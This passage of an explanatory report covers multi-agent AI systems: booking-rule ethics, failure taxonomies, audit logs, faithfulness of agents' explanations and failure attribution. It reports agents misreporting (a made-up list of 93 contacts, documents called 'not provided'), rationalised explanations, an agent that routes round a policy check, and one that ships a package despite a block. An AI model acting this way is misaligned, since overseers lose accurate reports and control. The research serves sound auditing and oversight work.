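| Strict priority | Rule 3 if beneficence comes first, Rule 2 if justice does | The order of the principles, and how close two results must be to count as a tie |
| Weighting | Rule 3 if one more appointment is worth more than about 16 points of gap, otherwise Rule 2 | The weights, fixed in advance, and the separate score for each principle |
| Minimum thresholds | Rule 2, the only rule that meets both | The thresholds, and what happens if no option passes or several do |
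| Case-by-case judgement | Depends on who decides | Written reasons, a named decision-maker, and a test of whether similar cases get similar decisions |

Ranking the principles in strict order is predictable, but a lower principle then counts only when options tie on the higher one. If beneficence ranked above justice, a single extra appointment would justify any gap between the groups.

Weighting lets every principle count, but the decision can depend on a weight that nobody can defend very well. A combined score also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that agents trained on human feedback can't really justify a decision beyond the fact that it maximised the reward. An auditor therefore needs the score for each principle as well as the total.

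Minimum thresholds are the easiest to check. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026), like Ahn, apply pass-or-fail conditions before any trade-offs, and they point out that sometimes no action passes. If the clinics required 61 appointments instead of 58 and kept the 5-point limit on the gap, every booking rule would fail. If several rules passed, the agents could still choose different ones, so they also need a shared way to break ties.

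Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, defends case-by-case deliberation, though only among options that meet a basic moral threshold. Yaacov objects to fixed weights because deliberation can change our understanding of a situation, and the old weights then no longer fit. This is a good objection, but agents need to predict each other to coordinate, and an agent that reconsiders everything each time is hard to predict. Case-by-case judgement therefore seems better suited to one patient's appeal than to the weekly booking rule.

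The most sensible approach for the clinics is to apply the thresholds first, use one agreed welfare function to choose among the rules that pass, and refer the matter to people if no rule passes. They should also change the network's fallback from Rule 1 to Rule 2, so that a deadlock would lose at most two appointments compared with Rule 3. The maximin agent would then have no reason to compromise, so the board that sets the justice threshold should approve the fallback too.

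### Teams that fail despite a common goal

Agents with the same owner and the same goal can also fail as a team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which language-model agents work together, for example to write software. Six of them, running on 2024 models, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, though the tasks differed between systems.

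Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. In the final version of their study, which covers 1,642 runs, flaws in the system's design account for 44% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and poor checking of results for 24%. In an earlier version, based on just over 200 runs, the shares were 42%, 37% and 21%. The most common failures in that version were repeating a step (17%), acting against one's own reasoning (14%) and failing to ask for clarification (12%).

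The label "misalignment between agents" is somewhat misleading, because Cemri and colleagues include acting against one's own reasoning and drifting off the task, both of which an agent can do alone. Failing to ask, withholding information and ignoring another agent together make up only 13% of failures in the earlier version. In one case of withholding, an agent knew from the documentation that a username had to be a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with an email address.

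The counts are also approximate because a language model labelled most of the runs. In a comparison, it found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked.

Redesign helped even when the underlying model stayed the same. Clearer roles raised the success rate of ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, by 9.4 percentage points. An extra check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points, though ChatDev still failed more than half of its tasks. In a separate demonstration, Cemri, Pan and colleagues replaced a redundant agent in another system with one it had lacked and improved the agents' memory, which together raised the system's performance by 53%.

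Better models seem to help too. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers at IBM to apply the taxonomy to agents that diagnose computer outages. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure, and runs with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. They advise treating a task as finished only when there is outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, and using ordinary code to control when the agents stop.

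Later work suggests that Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy misses many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies failures that developers reported on GitHub, and 63% of them belong to types with no counterpart in that taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy is more detailed on coordination, however. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a new taxonomy for each system from that system's records. It sorts failures by whether the repair belongs in the software around the agents, in one agent's role or in the agents' knowledge of the subject.

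Shekkizhar and colleagues extended this work to agents with different principals, using more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents with a directory of their peers often contacted nobody unless the task named the missing documents. Some then reported a document as "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted had it. Automated tools did much of the labelling, so the study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they do.

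### Four remedies and the 93 contacts

In the Australian case of the 93 contacts, an empty file led a group of agents to look for a list that had never existed. The case is a useful test of the usual remedies. Reid and colleagues suggest that several factors may have contributed to the error: claims that agents pass on in ordinary language are hard to verify, agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, and agents often lose track of the overall goal.

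Shared conventions are the easiest remedy. For example, agents might agree that a user's statement about their own records outweighs anything an agent has inferred. Conventions work well when everyone gains by following them, as with driving on the same side of the road. But nothing forces an agent to apply a convention, and these agents had already disregarded direct corrections.

With structured handoffs, agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. If the handoff had included a field for the number of entries, and ordinary code had compared that number with the file, the check would have exposed the empty list immediately. Without the comparison, an agent could have entered "93" anyway. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists four kinds of handoff failure. In an urgent referral, the flag could be missing (data gap), refer to the wrong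 patient (referential drift), change from "urgent" to "soon" (signal corruption), or reach an agent that can't book urgent appointments (capability gap). Fixed fields can help with the first three, but not with the capability gap.

An orchestrating agent assigns work and keeps the others on task. It could have ended the search only if it could cancel tasks and restore an earlier saved state, since messages from people had failed. If it ran on the same model as the others, it might also have accepted the list as accurate. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests with a growing team of agents, neither central coordination nor direct contact between agents was consistently better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how other arrangements fail. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, the majority view replaced a correct minority view.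 When they worked in sequence, later agents made confident forecasts without checking whether the earlier ones had any evidence.

Explicit norms state what agents must or must not do, for example that no agent may work on recovering a file until its owner confirms that it existed. An auditor can check the records to see whether agents complied, but a norm prevents violations only if it is enforced. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and told the others to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The warning was only a message, whereas a release system that refused blocked packages would have prevented the second agent from shipping it.

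Because of the 93 contacts, agents need a structured handoff with an automatic check, and a norm that work stops when the check fails. A single owner can install both, and a federated agreement can require them. In an open setting, nobody can impose either on a stranger's agent, but an owner can still have ordinary software check incoming claims before its own agent acts on them. Owners probably should do this, because Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents never checked claims on their own initiative.

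## How to make the system's behaviour intelligible

A check at the handoff could have stopped the search for the 93 contacts, but people would still have needed to find out why the agents had started it. Whether an answer is intelligible depends on who is asking. Suppose a patient with a free agent gets no appointment under Rule 1 of the invented booking network. She wants to know why, and whether she can do anything about it. The engineer who runs the booking system wants to know why 19 of the 64 appointments went unused. An auditor wants to know whether every agent kept to the booking rule.

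People who build such systems divide the audience in a similar way. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. The interviewees thought that developers need to see a system's inner workings to find bugs, while users mainly need to know what it can and cannot do. People responsible for compliance need a record of actions and data that they can check. These needs can conflict, because a full message log would overwhelm the patient, while a summary simple enough for her would leave out what the auditor needs. The clinics should therefore write a separate explanation for each audience, all based on the same records.

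### Why explaining each agent is not enough

The patient's agent can truthfully report that it searched and found no open slot, and each paid agent can truthfully report that it held several slots to improve its user's chances. But even a perfect explanation of all 100 agents would leave out the main reason her agent found none, which is that the booking rule rewarded agents for holding slots their users might never need. The clinics could explain more by telling her that a patient with a free agent has a 23% chance of using an appointment under Rule 1 and a 60% chance under Rule 2. They could also use the record of holds to tell her how many slots were on hold when her agent searched and later went unused. Neither explanation requires examining the inside of any agent.

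Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, give three reasons why explaining each part of a system does not explain the whole. First, the explanations come in forms that cannot be compared, such as a heat map of an image for one part and a list of actions for another. Second, errors take time to appear. A misreading at one step may distort the plan two steps later and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Third, a system that handles many requests at once can produce thousands of partial explanations for a single failure.

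They also argue that SHAP, a popular way to explain predictions, does not carry over to multi-agent systems. SHAP compares the results for every combination of present and absent inputs, then divides the credit among the inputs. In the invented referral chain, the inputs are five agents, and no referral gets through if any agent is missing, so every combination except the complete chain scores zero. SHAP would then give each agent exactly a fifth of the credit, even if one of them was losing nearly all the flags.

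Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Conversable Complexity*. Because language-model agents communicate in ordinary language, people can read how a group reached a decision and question its members. Agents also leave traces in shared files and tools. In one simulated society, researchers used the agents' stored memories to track how news spread. This approach could work well for the referral chain, whose agents pass information to one another. It is less helpful in the booking network, where the agents never communicate and the only shared trace is the list of holds.

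### Does explicability deserve to be a principle?

Some critics doubt that explicability is a principle, because it only supports the other four. For example, if a doctor must explain an AI system so that a patient can give informed consent, the duty to explain already follows from respect for autonomy. Defenders reply that the principles of medical ethics mediate between general moral theories and particular cases, and were never meant to be ultimate ends. They say explicability can do the same while serving the other principles. This defence seems good, but the dispute makes little practical difference to a designer, because both sides would want the clinics to be able to trace a lost flag.

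Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs explaining depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on what made it. We do not expect people to explain everything they decide, but we do expect a bank to explain why it refused a loan. Requiring all AI to be explicable would therefore rule out many harmless and useful systems.

Robbins also argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, in which case we can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. This is the "catch" in the title. It follows that a decision that needs an explanation should not be left to an opaque system.

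The catch seems overstated, because people can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. The clinics know that a referral's urgency should not depend on the doctor's writing style, but they could not write down rules for interpreting every possible letter. The point about decisions is more convincing, but it needs some adjustment for multi-agent systems. The 19 empty appointments resulted from 70 agents' separate choices under a rule the clinics had chosen, and no agent decided to leave them empty. The decision most in need of an explanation is therefore the clinics' choice of rule, which a requirement covering only the agents' decisions would miss.

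Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people often have to decide what to do with its output. This is a reply to other critics, who hold that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, recruiters with an 85% accurate assistant chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

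These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods make little difference to how well people use AI advice, though a few studies found improvements when researchers tailored the explanations to the task. There are also procedural reasons to explain decisions, since people need explanations to challenge mistakes and plan their lives, even if the explanations do not make the decisions more accurate.

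Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that an opaque system may support them as long as their explanation does not rely on the system. People should do more than check its output. On this view, a language model could point out missing information in a referral letter, but a doctor should decide how urgent the case is. Rule 2 also does well by this standard because a lottery is easy to explain.

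### What to record

All these explanations depend on records. In the invented network, each record should carry a referral or booking number so people can connect entries from different organisations.

| Record | What it should contain | A question it could settle (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Sender, recipient and content | Did the agent receive the referral with its "urgent" flag? |
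| Tool calls | Tool, inputs, result, and any failed attempts | Did the agent try to book an urgent slot and fail? |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do, and who approved exceptions | Was the agent allowed to change the flag? |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tools in use | Did the losses begin after an update? |
| State | What the agent had in memory and what it retrieved | Was the agent using an old copy of the referral? |
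| Timing | The start, end and order of steps | Did an agent release a slot too late for anyone else to use it? |

Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way round it.

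An agent's state is harder to record, because its behaviour depends on everything in its context at the time. One of Naik and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, since corrupted information could get in. The log should also show both which memories the agent had stored and which it retrieved.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from five things an auditor needs to establish: the action, its context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each requires a different property of the record.

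| Dimension | Question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the necessary details kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals, and how much is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record can settle, and the delay before a violation comes to light |
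| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can people trust the record? | Level of protection from 0 to 3, and the cost of verifying it |

A record can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Suppose the invented network's logs contain 95 of the week's 100 flagged handoffs, and the five missing ones belong to five different referrals. Coverage is 95%, but the clinics can follow only 15 of the 20 referrals from end to end. The explicability threshold applies to every lost referral, so 95% coverage may not be enough.

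Checking an action against a policy has three possible results: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field the log never includes, the result is always the third, however many events the log contains. For example, if a booking log identified each agent but not the patient it was booking for, nobody could check the limit of one hold per patient. Designers can apply this result by writing the policies first and then listing the fields needed to check them. The proof covers only rules that a machine can check, and a rule such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the patient" is much harder to check from a log.

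At level 0 of evidence integrity, someone could alter the record unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry creates a mismatch with the hash in the next one. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without trusting the organisation that kept it. Even level 3 does not show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it. If an agent recorded 93 contacts for an empty file, level 3 would protect that false entry too.

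Recording tool calls need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then signs and stores a record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its main weakness, a serious one for multi-agent systems, is that it recorded which agent acted but not the full chain of agents that had passed on the task.

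The researchers built this program and the other tools they used as evidence, and they have not yet audited a single system on all five dimensions. They also do not say how high the thresholds should be. The framework is still a good checklist for designing a log, but it does not show when a log is good enough.

### Recording the work as well as the messages

A complete log of what agents did can still leave out what they were supposed to do. If no message about a referral arrives for two days, the log may not show whether the booking is finished, waiting for a doctor or forgotten. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, address this with a record called iCORE, which has three parts:

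- The cooperation graph shows the agents' actions, what those actions produced, and which later actions used the results.
- The obligation graph shows each piece of work, how it relates to other work, which agent has it and its status, such as "blocked", "submitted" or "accepted".
- The audit map links each change in the work to the action that caused it and the evidence that justifies it.

For an urgent referral, "book an appointment" would count as accepted only with evidence of a confirmed booking, not just an agent's message claiming to have made one.

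The record produces two scores. Soundness is the weighted share of obligations for which every relevant claim has valid evidence. Assignment stability is the weighted share for which no other available agent would be expected to do better by more than a set margin. The overall score is their average:

quality = (soundness + assignment stability) ÷ 2

The two scores should also appear separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, because a system that assigned all its work well could still score 0.5 with no valid evidence for any of that work.

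In the case of the 93 contacts, an iCORE check could have rejected the task of recovering the list, because no valid evidence showed that the list had ever existed. But if the rules for valid evidence had allowed a file's name to count as evidence of its contents, the task would have passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three agents on small structured tasks, some with planted faults. One version of iCORE only observed the full record. Another also sent the agents diagnoses and checked their proposed repairs. The table shows the weighted share of required work that each system got right.

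| System | Controlled runs | Runs with a language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best of four systems with a partial record or none | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| Full record, observation only | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record, with diagnoses and checked repairs | 0.789 | 0.667 |

Only observing the full record gave worse results than the best of the four simpler systems. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the top row takes the best of four results in each column, but it suggests that a better record helps only if someone acts on it. With diagnoses and checked repairs, the share of correct work rose by 15 percentage points in the controlled runs and 31 points in the runs with a language model. That model had only half a billion parameters and chose from a limited set of options, so the size of the gain may be a poor guide to what capable agents would gain in open-ended work.

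### Can people believe an agent's own explanation?

It would be much easier to ask the agents why they acted. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how far people could rely on the answers by having six language models from 2025 play poker against one another and against five fixed-strategy programs. Each model explained its reasoning before every action and kept scores for every opponent on traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers could therefore compare each model's explanations, its beliefs about its opponents and its actions.

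An explanation counted as "rationalised" if it contradicted the evidence, gave an implausible justification or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. Fixed rules and a group of language-model judges each assessed the explanations.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the judges | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
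| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After five | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The judges called 77% of explanations for high-risk actions rationalised, compared with 38% for other actions. Explanations were therefore less reliable for the actions people would probably most want explained. The judges also called more explanations rationalised at later stages of the hand. Some of this rise may come from the judges, who were less reliable in complicated positions, but the fixed rules also flagged more rationalised explanations as the hand went on.

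The numerical profiles were more informative. Wang and colleagues changed one score at a time, by an amount that would move a score of 0.5 up to about 0.92 or down to about 0.08. About a quarter of decisions changed, mostly in the expected direction. This is evidence that the recorded beliefs affected the models' decisions, so logging such beliefs may be worthwhile even where the written explanations are poor.

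The judges' verdicts on whether a model had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's traits matched the players' actual behaviour almost perfectly. Their finer scores matched it much less consistently, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.72. If the clinics use a language model to review explanations, they should ask it whether an explanation contradicts the record rather than ask for a mark out of ten.

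Even an explanation that passes these checks may not give the real reason for an action, because several other explanations might also fit the cards and the move. Newer models may do better than those in the experiment. Najarro and colleagues cite recent evidence that models have some real but limited ability to report on their own internal states, and recommend checking what agents say against other evidence. The clinics should avoid this problem by generating the patient's explanation from the booking records. Under Rule 2, they could tell her that they drew 64 names from 100 and that hers was not among them.

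### What intelligibility costs

One of Naik and colleagues' interviewees said that transparency is essential for long-term trust, but that customers first want proof that a system works, so transparency tends to become a priority only after they depend on the system. This is the "catch-22" of the paper's title. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. These are individual impressions from a single company, but waiting is risky because nobody can recover details that the system never recorded.

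The dilemma is less severe than it seems, because showing that a system works also requires records. The clinics need attendance data to show that patients use at least 58 appointments a week. They could reasonably start by recording everything needed to check their three thresholds, then improve the displays and summaries.

If an agent saves its entire context at every step and the context grows steadily, a run twice as long needs about four times as much storage. Saving only the changes avoids most of this growth. After a short time, the clinics could also delete detailed records that nobody needs, provided they keep everything relevant to a lost flag or an appeal.

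Privacy is a harder problem, because a detailed log of referrals is also a collection of medical records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full logs can conflict with laws that require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, and they do not establish which techniques would protect privacy while keeping enough detail for an audit. In the invented network, locating a lost flag requires the referral number, the flag, the time, and the agent and its version, but not the diagnosis. Finding out whether unusual wording caused the loss requires the doctor's letter. The doctor could keep the letter and the shared log could contain its hash, so an investigator could later confirm nobody had changed the letter.

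A hash does not hide a fact that has only a few possible values. If a log stored only the hash of "urgent" or "routine", anyone could compute both hashes and see which one matched. To prevent this, the system would have to add a secret random value to the fact before hashing it.

The companies that supply the agents may also object that full logs would reveal their instructions and methods. The clinics can answer many questions using only records of each agent's inputs and outputs and a code for the version in use. They would need more only to find out why an agent dropped a flag, rather than where. The agreement between the clinics and the companies should settle in advance who may see that further material, since a company has little reason to volunteer it after its agent has failed.

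## How to trace causes and assign responsibility

When an urgent referral arrives without its flag, the clinics in the invented example have three separate tasks. The first is to find the cause, including which agent lost the flag and at which step. The second is to judge whether anyone is at fault for failing to do something they should have done. The third is to decide who must answer to the patient and put things right.

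The three answers can differ. Suppose a summarising agent dropped the flag because the clinics had never told its supplier that referral letters might contain one. The agent caused the loss, but the clinics are at fault. The patient mainly needs someone to book her an urgent appointment today, whoever is at fault.

The tasks also require different evidence. Finding a cause requires logs and sometimes a replay of the run. Judging fault requires a rule that was in force at the time. Deciding who must answer requires only an agreement or a law, so the clinics can settle it before anything goes wrong.

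### Finding the decisive error

Research on failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run, mostly looks for the decisive error. This is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal version that amounts to:

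decisive step = min{i : correcting step i makes the run succeed}

Everything before the corrected step stays the same, and the later agents respond to the correction. The definition excludes harmless mistakes, because correcting them would not change the result. It also identifies the original mistake rather than later copies of it. If the third agent in the referral chain drops the flag and the fourth could have restored it from the doctor's letter, correcting either agent's error would save the referral, but the definition selects the third agent's because it came first.

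*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. Another compared the two rankings at step 16 and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, because the ranking retrieved at step 12 included the film.

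Who&When (2025), the first benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a failure, contains 184 failed runs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

Those figures are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the same benchmark with no special method. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39%. The newer Opus 5 scored 36% on long runs, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, so the two models may differ by a single run.

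DeFA does better by first mapping which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces how their effects spread, and asks a language model which correction would have made the run succeed. Its best scores on Who&When are 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step. On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, it scores 80.3% for the step. Its agent score there is 85.4%, based on the 89 runs that count towards that score.

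Attribution can be useful even when it is far from perfect. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, the agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method.

### Auditing the handoffs

Knowing where an agent got its information does not show whether the agent misused it. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, therefore check what happens to information at each important handoff. Their method has four steps:

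1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depended on, repeated, contradicted or repaired.
2. The method selects at most two likely sources for each step, which leaves far fewer handoffs to check.
3. The model judges how the receiving agent used each source. "Kept" covers faithful use, as well as cases where the agent didn't use the source or the evidence is too thin. "Breach" means that the receiving agent may have introduced an error, for example by misreading the source or adopting a claim nobody had verified. Other labels cover errors that the agent inherited or repaired.
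4. The model reads the whole run together with these findings and picks the decisive error. Every step remains a candidate, even if the audit found nothing wrong with it.

In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The misreading is a breach, while an agent that only repeated it would have inherited the error. Likewise, if one referral agent changes "urgent" to "soon" and another faithfully passes on "soon", only the first commits a breach.

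Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from the two benchmarks. Some failures arose naturally, and researchers injected the others.

| System that failed | Origin of the failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| CaptainAgent | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |
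| MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five groups | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

BLADE's average score combines very different results. For Magentic-One, it finds the right step in 81% of injected failures and 31% of natural ones. Run length explains some of this gap, since BLADE's score on the injected failures falls to 56% when runs have more than seven agent steps. Injected errors may also be easier to spot.

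The audits help only modestly. Adding them to the map of dependencies raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four groups where Guo and colleagues tried it. Of the decisions that BLADE marked as breaches, 59.5% were the decisive error in the injected Magentic-One failures, but only 11.9% were in the natural failures. A breach is a reason to look at a step more closely, but it would be unfair to bill a supplier because of a breach alone.

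If the clinics keep the flag in a fixed field, ordinary code can find where it was lost without a model. Methods like BLADE are more useful for free text, such as a summary that turns "needs to be seen this week" into "would benefit from a review". Guo and colleagues put the cost of analysing all 1,228 runs at about $1.90, so cost is not much of a reason to avoid these methods.

### How far to trust the scores

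*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) points out that in several attribution benchmarks, the correct answers used for scoring are also judgements. Who&When Pro avoids this by using errors that the researchers introduced themselves, so the cause of each failure is known. They replayed a successful run up to some step, injected an error there and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they kept the run only if it then failed, and puts the total at 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

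However, an injected error can leave traces that have nothing to do with the mistake. In 636 of the 811 injected Magentic-One runs, one field of the log revealed the faulty step, and Guo and colleagues had to remove it before testing. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another such trace in a system called ALFAgent, whose logs normally include the agent's reasoning but stop including it after an injected error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, finds the error in 310 of 311 runs.

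Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these answers scored almost 100%. When the researchers added reasoning after the faulty step, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9. The traces are therefore mainly a reason to distrust judges trained on the benchmark. DeFA and BLADE use models without that training, so their scores are probably more reliable, though scores on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones.

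On another benchmark, a simple classifier that looked at the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% accuracy. The classifier was right on 66% of injected failures and 20% of natural ones, compared with 48% and 55% for GPT-4.1, so which one scores higher depends on the mix of failures. The clinics should therefore test an attribution tool on failures from their own network that people have already investigated.

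Zheng and colleagues claim, more hopefully, that a model's internal activations contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. A small model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, but a classifier using the model's activations found it in 48%. Because the classifier was trained on labelled runs, it may partly have learned where in a run errors tend to occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor in this kind of research.

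### Replaying the run

Anyone who names a decisive error from a transcript is predicting what would have happened in a run that never took place. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such claims need an executed replay, or at least a method that has proved accurate when checked against replays. In a replay, the investigator restores the system to a saved state, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue.

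Few researchers restore a saved state and continue the same agent from it. Liao and colleagues, for example, instead have a language model judge whether a repair would have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, and neither model found more than three that used this method.

Data on attacks against agents show how labels can mislead. About 85% of the test cases delivered the attack through responses from online services. That route also accounted for about 85% of the successful attacks, which makes it look especially dangerous if the mix of test cases is ignored. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show a difference between the routes.

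A replay can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They restored each state with the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of "random" choices, and compared the result with the live run. The restored copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate, and in 20 of them at the 20% rate.

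The saved states left out the live run's position in the random sequence, so the copies drew different numbers than the live run did and met different tool failures. Once the researchers restored the position as well, all 24 copies matched the live run. Before that, the copies had agreed with one another in every state, so an investigator who compared only copies would have missed the error.

The experiment shows that an investigator should first replay a run with no changes and check that it matches the original. It doesn't show that this kind of error leads people to blame the wrong agent, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and every run ended with the same final result.

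An exact match may be impossible when an outside company hosts the model. The clinics could then replay the referral many times, both with the flag restored and without it. If the patient got an urgent slot in 19 of 20 replays with the flag and 1 of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the missing flag affected the outcome. But the clinics can do this only if every company in the chain agrees to rerun its agent and keeps the old version available. In a federated setting, the agreement should require both. In an open setting, a replay will rarely be possible.

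### When either fault would have been enough

Some failures have no decisive error. Suppose, in the invented example, that the summarising agent drops a flag that the scheduling agent would have ignored anyway because someone had set up that agent wrongly.

| Patient's booking (invented example) | Scheduler acts on flags | Scheduler ignores flags |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser keeps the flag | Urgent | Routine |
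| Summariser drops the flag | Routine | Routine |

In this run, the summariser and the scheduler were both at fault, and correcting either one alone would still have led to a routine booking. Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular fault. Neither fault passes that test here, although the patient was clearly harmed. A search for the decisive error also fails, because no single correction rescues the run. Who&When Pro can't show how often this happens, because it includes only runs in which one injected error was enough to turn success into failure.

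The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that handles such cases:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the fault in question. The outcome would depend on the summariser's fault only if the scheduler were repaired, so k is 1 and the degree is one half. The same is true of the scheduler, with the roles reversed. A fault that passes the "but for" test has a k of 0 and a degree of 1. If each of the five agents in the referral chain would have lost the flag regardless of the others, each would have a degree of one fifth.

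These degrees are not shares of the blame, because they can add up to more than 1. Suppose that a referral gets through if either the flag or a copy of the doctor's letter arrives, but one agent loses the flag and another loses the letter. Correcting either agent would save the referral, so each has a degree of 1, and the total is 2. Using these degrees to divide the cost of the harm would therefore charge for it twice.

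Du and Chen built this measure into Audita, an auditing system designed for fleets of robots. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, Audita first sets aside any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then grades the remaining causes and replays the events to check that removing each one would have averted the harm or made it less likely. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the harm, each gets a grade of one half. A failure to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a halt, can also count as a cause.

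Audita's treatment of the scheduler seems to depend on whether the scheduler had received the doctor's original letter as well as the summary. If it had, and had ignored the flag in the letter, both faults would have contributed to the outcome, and each would get half the responsibility. If it had received only the summary, it would have had no flag to ignore, so its fault would have played no part in this failure and Audita would probably clear it. The clinics should still repair it, because otherwise it will ignore the next flag that reaches it.

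In tests with teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of a language-model judge's. Audita assigned no blame on records of genuine accidents, whereas the judges always blamed someone. Du and Chen created the accident benchmark themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

Audita can also clear agents completely only if all their influence on one another passes through recorded messages. The invented booking agents affect one another only by taking slots, so the clinics would have to record a message each time an agent takes one.

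### From cause to fault

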